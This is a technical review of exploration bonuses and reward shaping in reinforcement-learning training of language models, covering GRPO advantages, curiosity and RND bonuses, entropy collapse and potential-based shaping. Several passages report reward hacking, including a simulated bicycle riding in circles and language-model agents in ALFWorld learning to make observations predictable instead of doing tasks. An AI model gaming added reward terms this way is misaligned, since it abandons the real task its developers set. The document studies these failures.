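# Intrinsic exploration bonuses in training language models for multi-step reasoning

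## Background: rewards, advantages and exploration bonuses

Reinforcement learning trains a system by measuring how well its actions turn out, using a number called the reward, and making the better-rewarded actions more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps of reasoning. Usually the model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and only a correct answer is rewarded. This works when the model already gets a question right some of the time. If it never does, every attempt receives a reward of zero, so there is no basis for making some attempts more likely than others.

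One proposed remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward that the training system itself computes and gives to attempts that are unfamiliar, uncertain or different from one another. The idea is older than language models. Researchers developed it for agents that play video games and navigate mazes, and most bonuses now used for text derive from a few methods of that period.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

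Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), applies these terms to text. The state is the question and everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy, the rule that picks actions, is the language model, which gives every possible next token a probability. A rollout is one complete sampled response, including its reasoning and final answer.

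Suppose we ask a model how much three adults and four children pay in total if adult tickets cost 12 dollars and child tickets cost 7. The answer is 64 dollars. Once the model has written "three adults pay 36 dollars and four children pay", the state is the question plus those words, and the action is the next token, ideally "28".

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. Yang and colleagues point out that the only randomness is in the policy's own choice of tokens. In a video game, by contrast, enemies also move unpredictably. This difference affects what a bonus can accidentally reward.

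### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is usually 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. A program called the verifier checks the answer. In the tickets example it checks whether the response ends in 64, and for a programming task it might run a set of tests.

The verifier checks only the final answer. A rollout that calculates 3 × 12 as 34 and 4 × 7 as 30 still earns the full reward, because the two errors cancel and the sum is still 64.

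A process reward goes to the intermediate steps instead. It normally comes from a process reward model (PRM), a separately trained model that scores each step. A good PRM would give both faulty multiplications low scores. Training one requires labeled steps. People can judge each step by hand, or software can continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Using software is cheaper, though Yang and colleagues cite evidence that its labels are often worse than human ones. Either way, a PRM's score is an estimate and can be wrong, unlike a check of the final answer against 64.

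### From rewards to advantages

Training doesn't use the raw reward directly. It uses the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than some baseline: tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, tokens with a negative one less likely. Much current work computes it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and the trainer standardizes the rewards within that group:

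A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In one example, the model generates three rollouts for the ticket question. The first adds $36 and $28 to get $64. The second prices all seven people as children for $49, adds the extra $5 for each of the three adults, and also gets $64. The third computes $36 and $28 correctly but adds them to get $54. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so both correct rollouts get an advantage of +0.71 and the incorrect one gets −1.41. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of any token, and its original form penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

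Now suppose all three rollouts are wrong. The rewards are all 0, so their mean and standard deviation are also 0, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The model therefore learns nothing from the question, even though one rollout slipped only in the last addition while another misread the prices. The same happens when all the rollouts are correct, but this matters less because the model has less left to learn from the question.

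Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how much a group teaches. If k of G rollouts are correct, the size of the basic GRPO update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G−k))/G. This is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group agrees. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group agrees is

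p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a question one time in twenty, a group of eight answers will be all right or all wrong about 66% of the time, and nearly always all wrong. Bay and Yearick examined how this affects a real set of questions using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with records of how often the open model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. With groups of eight, a common size, 44% of the problems would produce no GRPO signal.

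One response is to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a refinement of GRPO that later experiments often use as the stronger baseline, keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. This stops the discarded groups from diluting the update, but a question the model always fails still contributes nothing. It is unclear how much this hurts training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants across training checkpoints and reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong questions and relative performance. However, a weaker model fails more questions anyway, so the correlation doesn't establish that all-wrong groups caused the weaker performance.

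GRPO derives from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from each partial response, and uses that prediction as the baseline. PPO can therefore give different tokens different advantages without sampling a whole group of responses, but the critic is typically about as large as the policy and requires a lot of extra memory and computation.

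GRPO can also use process rewards. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a PRM scores every step of every rollout, the trainer standardizes all the scores together, and each token receives the sum of the standardized scores from its own step onward. Suppose the PRM gives 1 to every step in the three ticket rollouts except the faulty addition, which gets 0. Standardizing turns each 1 into +0.35 and the 0 into −2.83. In the rollout that ends in 54, the tokens of the faulty addition get −2.83. The first multiplication is correct, but its tokens get −2.12 because their sum includes the later mistake, so step scores make credit finer but still penalize some sound reasoning.

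The rollout that priced everyone as a child first took a less obvious route to 64, but with outcome rewards alone it got the same +0.71 as the obvious one. In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) object that rollouts with the same result get the same advantage however different their reasoning, so nothing in the reward favors trying a new approach. Outcome-only training also tends to reduce the variety of what a model writes.

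### Exploration bonuses in their original form

An intrinsic reward is one that the training system computes from the learner's own state or history, and not from success at the task. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward meant to make the policy try what it has rarely tried. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form:

r = e + β·i

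Here e is the reward from the task, i is the bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts. β has less effect than it appears to under GRPO, because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. If every answer in a group is wrong and the trainer adds bonuses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 before standardizing, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, about as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. A bonus can therefore provide a training signal on a question that would otherwise give none, but that signal depends entirely on the bonus.

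The simplest bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in a state N times, it earns

i = 1/√N

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Counting works well in a small maze but fails in a large space, where the agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Nearly every state it meets has a prior count of zero, so the counts don't distinguish a slightly new situation from a very new one.

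Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that they called a pseudo-count. It starts from a density model, which gives each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Call that probability ρ. Let the model learn from one more occurrence of the state and call the new probability ρ′. If the model behaved like a table of counts, ρ would be N/n, where n is the total number of observations, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

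N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If observing a state once more raises the probability a density model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03, the state's pseudo-count is about 2, but if the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. A smaller rise gives a higher pseudo-count, as if the state had already been observed more often. Because a density model gives similar states similar probabilities, a state can have a positive pseudo-count without ever having occurred.

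Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the small constant prevents division by zero. Their main demonstration was on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to nothing. Within 50 million frames of play, the agent with the bonus learned to navigate consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The pseudo-counts N̂ were rough. In a test on another game, they were only a fraction of the true counts, though they ranked common and rare events correctly.

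Curiosity takes another approach and pays for surprise. In the version by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, a network predicts what the next state will be, given the present state and the action, and the bonus is proportional to its squared error:

i = (η/2)·‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The constant η only sets the scale. The prediction is of features of the state rather than raw pixels, and the method depends heavily on which features are used. A second network learns them by predicting which action the agent took between two successive states. This requires it to represent whatever the agent's actions affect, but not things like leaves moving in the wind, which would otherwise stay unpredictable and keep producing a reward.

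In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with it typically ended up reaching the goal every time. They also trained agents on Atari games with curiosity as the only reward. With the Pathak features, these agents beat random play in 75% of the games. In some games they did worse than random because surprising events had little to do with scoring points.

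Random network distillation (RND) is simpler to run. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network whose weights are random and never change. It turns any input x into a meaningless but fixed list of numbers, f(x). Another network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on the inputs that the agent has met. The bonus is the error that remains:

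i = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones. If the predictor learned to copy the random network everywhere, the bonus would vanish even for new inputs. A small test with images of handwritten digits suggests that ordinary training doesn't go that far, since the error on a digit fell gradually as the training set included more examples of that digit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, compared with 15 for pseudo-counts. However, most of those RND runs used 1.97 billion frames, so the difference partly reflects the amount of play.

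### The noisy TV problem

A well-known weakness of using prediction error as an exploration bonus is that it rewards an agent for observing randomness that nobody can predict, when the bonus was meant to reward it for finding things it doesn't know yet. For example, an agent in front of a television showing static can collect the bonus indefinitely by staying there, because no amount of learning will make the next image predictable. Repeatedly flipping a coin would have the same effect.

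"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested the thought experiment by adding a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually settled on reaching the goal. The features from the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues gave little protection because they filter out only what the agent can't influence, and the agent's own action changed the channel.

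RND removes one source of the trouble because its target is a fixed function with no randomness, but the pictures themselves are still novel. When *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave an agent a television that showed a new image of white noise each time, RND still gave its highest bonuses for watching it. The predictor's input therefore matters a good deal. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests RND in a grid world where half the cells emit random pixels, using the pixels as input in one run and the agent's position in another. Positions soon become familiar because they repeat, unlike the random pictures.

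An older solution to the noisy-TV problem is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error. The agent then stops earning reward for watching static once its predictions stop improving. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and this solution to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation in large systems, which is a large part of why bonuses that need less computation, such as RND, became popular.

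In text generation, the environment adds no randomness of the kind a noisy television does, but the policy can add its own. A response that continues "three adults pay 36 dollars" with odd words is improbable, unfamiliar and hard to predict, so a poorly designed bonus would reward it.

### What changes with a language model

A game-playing agent usually starts by pressing buttons at random and needs the bonus to reach its first success. A pretrained language model can already produce sensible attempts at most questions. In the Big-Math records, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 tries on only 4.0% of the problems. Plain sampling therefore already explores fairly well, and a bonus has less to add than it had in Montezuma's Revenge. A bonus can also undo some of what the model learned in pretraining, because it pushes the model toward unfamiliar text, most of which is nonsense.

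There are also far more possible texts than positions in a maze. Llama-3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which allows more than 10^510 different responses of 100 tokens. Practically every response longer than a few words is new, so a bonus based on counting exact repeats would be the same for nearly all of them. A useful measure of novelty has to treat some texts as alike, and the designer has to decide which. "36 plus 28" and "28 plus 36" express nearly the same idea, whereas pricing everyone as a child first is a different way of solving the problem. Gao and colleagues warn that bonuses for individual tokens can spread exploration over superficial choices, like the order of the numbers in a sum.

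The last difference is that many answers can be checked exactly. The verifier can check whether 64 is right regardless of the bonus, so a training system can restrict the bonus to wrong answers, or to correct ones, and researchers can see at once whether accuracy suffered. But the verifier checks only the answer, not the bonus, and Yang and colleagues note that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. The exception is potential-based shaping, a restricted way of adding rewards that leaves the best policies unchanged under stated conditions.

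### Measuring success and variety

Accuracy on a single attempt can miss what exploration is meant to improve, so many experiments also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one question with success probability p and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves each question 30% of the time. On a single attempt (pass@1), the first model scores 50% and the second 30%. If a question counts as solved when any of eight attempts is correct (pass@8), the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores 94%. A bonus that preserves a wider range of approaches might therefore raise pass@8 while leaving pass@1 unchanged or even lowering it. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether there is a way to pick out the right answer afterwards.

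Entropy measures variety directly, one token at a time. For a given state it is

H = −Σ π(v)·log π(v)

where the sum runs over every possible next token v and π(v) is the probability the policy gives it. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Entropy is cheap to track, and trainers often add it to the objective as a small bonus of its own to keep the policy from becoming nearly deterministic. It says little about ideas. A model that hesitates between "so", "thus" and "hence" before every line has plenty of entropy, and it may still solve the ticket problem the same way every time.

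## Observed training runs: how outcome-only rewards reduce variety

If a policy trained with GRPO answers every question 16 times in each epoch (one pass through the training questions), it has made 160 attempts at each question after ten epochs. The base model (the model before training) could make the same number of attempts. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared the two sets of attempts to find out what training on correctness alone adds and what it loses.

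### Fewer questions solved than by plain sampling

One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, using 7,500 questions from MATH as an easy set and 3,840 from DAPO's training data as a harder one. It tracked how many questions had been answered correctly at least once during training, and compared this with the count from an equal number of base model samples. The models in training were ahead at first, but they solved new questions more slowly as training went on and ended up having solved fewer than the base models. Poor generalization can't be the reason, because these were the training questions themselves.

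This is surprising because an unsolved question has no direct influence on training, since all its advantages are zero. If the policy learned each question separately, it would keep answering an unsolved question as the base model does until it found a correct answer, and training could do worse than plain sampling only by chance. The version of GRPO in these runs also penalized drift from the base model, which should have helped preserve the original behavior.

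Song and colleagues infer that the loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones, an effect they call the transfer of diversity degradation. The policy uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes its answers to one question less varied can do the same to its answers to another. Even a modest effect matters for hard questions. Suppose the base model solves a question once in 100 tries, which gives it an 80% chance of solving it at least once in 160 samples. If training on other questions halves the per-sample success rate, that chance drops to 55%.

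To test the explanation, they counted the distinct final answers to each question, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The model gave fewer distinct answers during training than the base model did, including on questions it had not yet answered correctly. The comparison on unsolved questions is imperfect because the questions still unsolved in training aren't exactly the ones the base model failed. But together with the lower number of questions solved, the drop in distinct answers makes the transfer explanation fairly convincing.

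The loss of variety was also only partial. In groups of eight answers, the GRPO-trained policy still gave an average of 4.8 distinct answers to unsolved questions and 2.3 to solved ones. Even the base model, with a large sampling budget, averaged fewer than 50 distinct answers per question. A trainer can therefore count answers, though not whole texts, and some bonuses use these counts.

Longer training sometimes also reduced performance on new questions. The Llama policy trained on the easy set did worse on test problems at step 700 than at step 100.

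### Entropy collapse

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy, which measures variety in the choice of each token rather than in final answers. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks, without any method for keeping entropy up. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and continued toward zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. Accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps, and more than 90% of each came in the first 800.

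Variety also falls outside benchmark experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide with logs from real runs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the relationship between entropy H and validation accuracy R:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the formula predicts a maximum accuracy of b − a. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero, so most of the possible improvement has happened by the time entropy is low.

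Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, then used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps of the same runs. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Runs with different training algorithms, including PRIME, which uses a PRM as well as the verifier, also followed the same curve, so changing how the trainer calculates advantages didn't change the accuracy reached at a given level of entropy.

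They also worked out why entropy falls. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every token in every state, the change after one small update is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log π(v), π(v)·A(v))

Here η is the learning rate, π(v) is the probability of token v and A(v) is its advantage. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which means that likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. Suppose the policy picks one token 90% of the time and another 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the common token leads to the right answer and training raises its probability to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rare token is the better one and training raises its probability to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50.

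In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy questions, where the policy's most likely answer is usually right and the reward mostly reinforces it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of collapse. It also finds that the speed of collapse depends on how tightly the trainer limits each update, how varied the training questions are, and whether the rollouts come from an older version of the policy. Models with more severe collapse also had less reliable confidence.

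A policy does not always have to lose entropy to become more accurate. Cui and colleagues say that the curve isn't universal, because other groups saw different patterns with other models or with rollouts from other policies. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards that were unrelated to correctness. Without the usual limit on update size, its entropy increased during training while its validation score improved.

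### The dispute over the limits of the base model

If training mostly reinforces what the policy already tends to write, it may never teach the policy to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each question. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

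During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage, although a model can guess the right number given enough attempts. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results also support this, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests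 by luck.

A better objection is that the training runs were too short. Longer training may help for a while, but it doesn't remove the limit. NVIDIA's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) continues training for many more steps. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL showed this could extend the range of problems a model can solve, but that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to decline.

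Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually produce any solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 tries, which makes its pass@256 about 0.3%. If training raises the success rate to 10%, pass@256 becomes almost 100%. This could be called sharpening, because the solution already had some probability, or a new ability, because 256 samples from the base model would almost never include the solution. The practical question is whether training makes more problems solvable within a realistic number of attempts.

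Recent evidence suggests that training with a verifier, commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), both adds to and takes away from the problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through ordinary RLVR training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

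The same work then grouped questions by how many of eight rollouts were correct and trained on one group at a time. Training on questions with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model on both benchmarks. Training on easier questions could lower it, and the declines were larger for questions the policy already solved more often. Rollouts that are all wrong provide no signal, so the gains presumably come from hard questions on which a later attempt succeeds. These results are the best evidence against the claim that training can only sharpen, and they also suggest that much of the damage comes from continuing to train on questions the policy can already solve.

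In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training lowered mean pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Gains and losses that nearly cancel would also explain this small change. The paper's own method raised mean pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of three rounds, it located the problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then continued with GRPO. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve, so this result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone could have achieved the improvement.

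Average scores can hide the loss of questions the model could solve before training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examined a method for preserving the ability to solve questions that the base model solves only occasionally, and found that most of the method's advantage came from not losing those questions. It recommends reporting how many questions the base model could solve but the trained model can't, alongside the final score.

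Evidence from inside the models still favors sharpening. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improved behavior by changing output probabilities and left the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This test is narrow, because a model could learn a new way to combine familiar steps without representing arithmetic errors any differently.

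### Whether restoring variety restores the solutions

These runs show that training only on correctness reduces variety, but they can't show that an exploration bonus would restore it. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model, which flattens its token probabilities, until its entropy matched that of the base model. With repeated attempts, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Lower entropy therefore accounts for only part of the loss, and making the model's token choices more random doesn't recover the rest.

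Intervening during training works better, though Cui and colleagues report that standard entropy bonuses were ineffective. They had more success restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which reduce entropy fastest. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for this method, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The better of two variants raised the score from 38.6 with GRPO to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion. Because the method adds no reward for novelty, the improvement shows that preserving entropy can help, but not that a bonus would.

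DAPO uses another adjustment that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that this prevents entropy collapse but that performance still stalls later. It also describes the opposite problem, entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise obscures the training signal.

Sampling more during training also has limits. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different numbers of GRPO rollouts per question. Average pass@1 rose from 45.4% with 8 rollouts to 48.7% with 32, then fell to 45.1% with 64. They got 48.9% with only 8 rollouts by adding short hints, such as the name of a theorem, to some prompts so that the policy tried different approaches. This took about a fifth as many tokens as the 32-rollout run. Randomly chosen hints worked better than the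 highest-ranked ones, which suggests that the variety itself was useful. But the hints came from another language model, and it is harder for a policy to find new approaches on its own with only a bonus to encourage it.

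## Mathematical results: what an added reward can change and what a bonus can guarantee

An exploration bonus can lead a policy to new solutions, but it can also change which behavior earns the most reward. One family of added rewards provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but these rewards have no effect under the usual form of GRPO, so they can't help exploration there. Other results show that the base model largely limits how much a bonus can shorten the search for a correct answer.

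### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, which adds terms to a reward to make learning easier, has a history of odd failures. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle received a reward for driving toward a goal but no penalty for driving away from it. The bicycle learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) mentions a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

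Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1, all rewards count equally. The bicycle would gain reward by approaching the goal and lose the same amount by moving away, so a full circle would earn nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that, for any choice of Φ, the extra reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

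The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_N:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only those two remain (a telescoping sum). The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state before the first action. If the last term is zero, shaping changes the total reward of every episode by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

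In the ticket problem, suppose Φ is 0.2 at the question, 0.5 after the model calculates the cost of the adult tickets, 0.8 after it calculates the cost of the children's tickets, and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8. They add up to −0.2, which is −Φ(s₀), and any other solution would get the same total.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in at least one task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even if the reward has to preserve the best policy for only a much smaller set of rules about how actions change the state.

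In text generation, the rule for moving from one state to the next is known: each new token is added to the existing text. Other safe rewards may therefore exist, and a simple one is a small bonus. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the bonuses for a rollout always total between 0 and 0.5, then no wrong rollout can earn more than a correct one. The bonus can still favor some correct solutions over others, and GRPO can greatly amplify its effect when it standardizes the rewards.

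### Why the final potential must be zero

The original theorem covers tasks that go on forever or always end in the same state. A language model's responses end in many different texts, each of which could have its own potential. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee can then fail. In his example, an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

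The same thing can happen with reasoning. Suppose Φ is 0.5 times the number of steps that a PRM has approved so far, and γ is 1. A rollout with five approved steps and a wrong answer earns 2.5 in total. A rollout with two approved steps and the correct answer earns only 2, 1 from shaping and 1 for the answer, so training would favor the wrong answer.

The solution is to set Φ to zero at the end of every episode. The last step of the wrong rollout then subtracts the 2.5, and the totals are 0 and 1, as they should be. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero would leave the earlier shaping rewards in the total. Grześ points out that the rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. For a language model, a response that reaches the maximum length therefore needs a final potential of zero too.

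Because the accumulated bonus is subtracted at the end, the step that produces the correct answer receives 1 − Φ, which is negative if Φ has grown beyond 1. The total reward is still correct, but early in training this negative reward may make the policy less likely to finish. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this in simulated robot tasks by keeping the potential below 0.9 when the reward for success is 1. Its potential comes from a small model that compares images and often makes mistakes. With potential-based shaping, these mistakes reduce the gain in learning speed but don't change which policy is best.

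### What is left of the potential under GRPO

GRPO with outcome rewards gives each rollout a single score. If γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to that score. Since s₀ is the question, every rollout in the group gets the same addition. With Φ(s₀) = 0.2, the ticket rewards of 1, 1 and 0 become 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2. The mean falls by 0.2 and the standard deviation stays at 0.47, so the advantages are still +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Three wrong answers each score −0.2 instead of 0 and still provide no training signal.

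Shaping does have an effect if the trainer gives each step its own return, the sum of the rewards from that step onward. The shaping terms telescope, so the return after state s changes by −Φ(s), whichever token the policy picks there. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, like the critic's prediction in PPO. It changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write "28" or "30", and "28" leads to a return of 1 while "30" leads to a return of 0. A basic policy-gradient update adds half the return to the score for "28" if the policy wrote "28", and subtracts half the return from that score if it wrote "30".

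| Potential of the state | Change if it picks "28" | Change if it picks "30" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| −5 | +3 | −2.5 | +0.25 |

A potential of 0.5, the true average return, removes the noise completely, while a potential of −5 adds so much that training would need far more samples to find the same direction. In general, the potential contributes −Φ(s) times the sum of the gradients of all the token probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The potential therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This result is exact only when the rollouts come from the current policy and the trainer doesn't clip or rescale the updates. GRPO clips and rescales them, so in practice the result is approximate.

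The process-reward version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes standardizes the step rewards before adding them up, which can make the trainer favor longer solutions. Suppose Φ is 0.5 for the question and zero at the end, and a group has one rollout with two steps and another with eight. Each rollout's shaping rewards add up to −0.5, so the mean over the ten steps is −0.1. Subtracting this mean adds 0.1 per step, which brings the short rollout's total to −0.3 and the long one's to +0.3. Adding up each rollout's rewards before standardizing them avoids this.

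*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly training can go when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Wang trained language-model agents with GRPO on tasks that included ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At each step, the agents received an added reward of λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φ measured how well they had predicted what they would observe next. With λ = 0.1, this could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total reward, compared with 10 for completing the task.

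When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts may differ mainly in their shaping reward. Standardizing then cancels λ, as it does the weight of any bonus, so lowering λ doesn't reduce the effect unless another small reward, such as a penalty for invalid actions, becomes more important. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and each time the agents ended up completing at most 1% of the ALFWorld tasks, having learned instead to make their surroundings predictable. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to that of agents without the shaping reward.

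This reward looked like potential-based shaping, but the theorem didn't cover it. Its potential depended on the agent's own predictions and wasn't zero at the end. The trainer also standardized the rewards of individual steps, so the gains and losses couldn't cancel.

### Whether a safe bonus can still encourage exploration

A potential that leaves the average update unchanged can't steer the policy toward unfamiliar reasoning. When every rollout on a question is wrong, step-level returns with a potential give individual tokens non-zero updates, but these average to zero and only add noise. A real exploration bonus would push the policy in a consistent direction.

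Potential-based shaping can help more when an agent learns the value of each action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for several methods of this kind, shaping leads to the same updates as starting with different value estimates. Shaping can therefore strongly influence early exploration, because an agent that starts with high estimates for untried actions will try them. GRPO doesn't learn action values, so it has no initial estimates.

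*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to add almost any exploration bonus without changing which policies are optimal. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when their total is subtracted from its reward. With γ = 1, bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to a final deduction of 0.6. At any point in the episode, the remaining bonuses and the final deduction add up to minus the bonuses already received, so the agent's next action can't change that sum. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on what the agent does later, a condition that curiosity and RND both meet.

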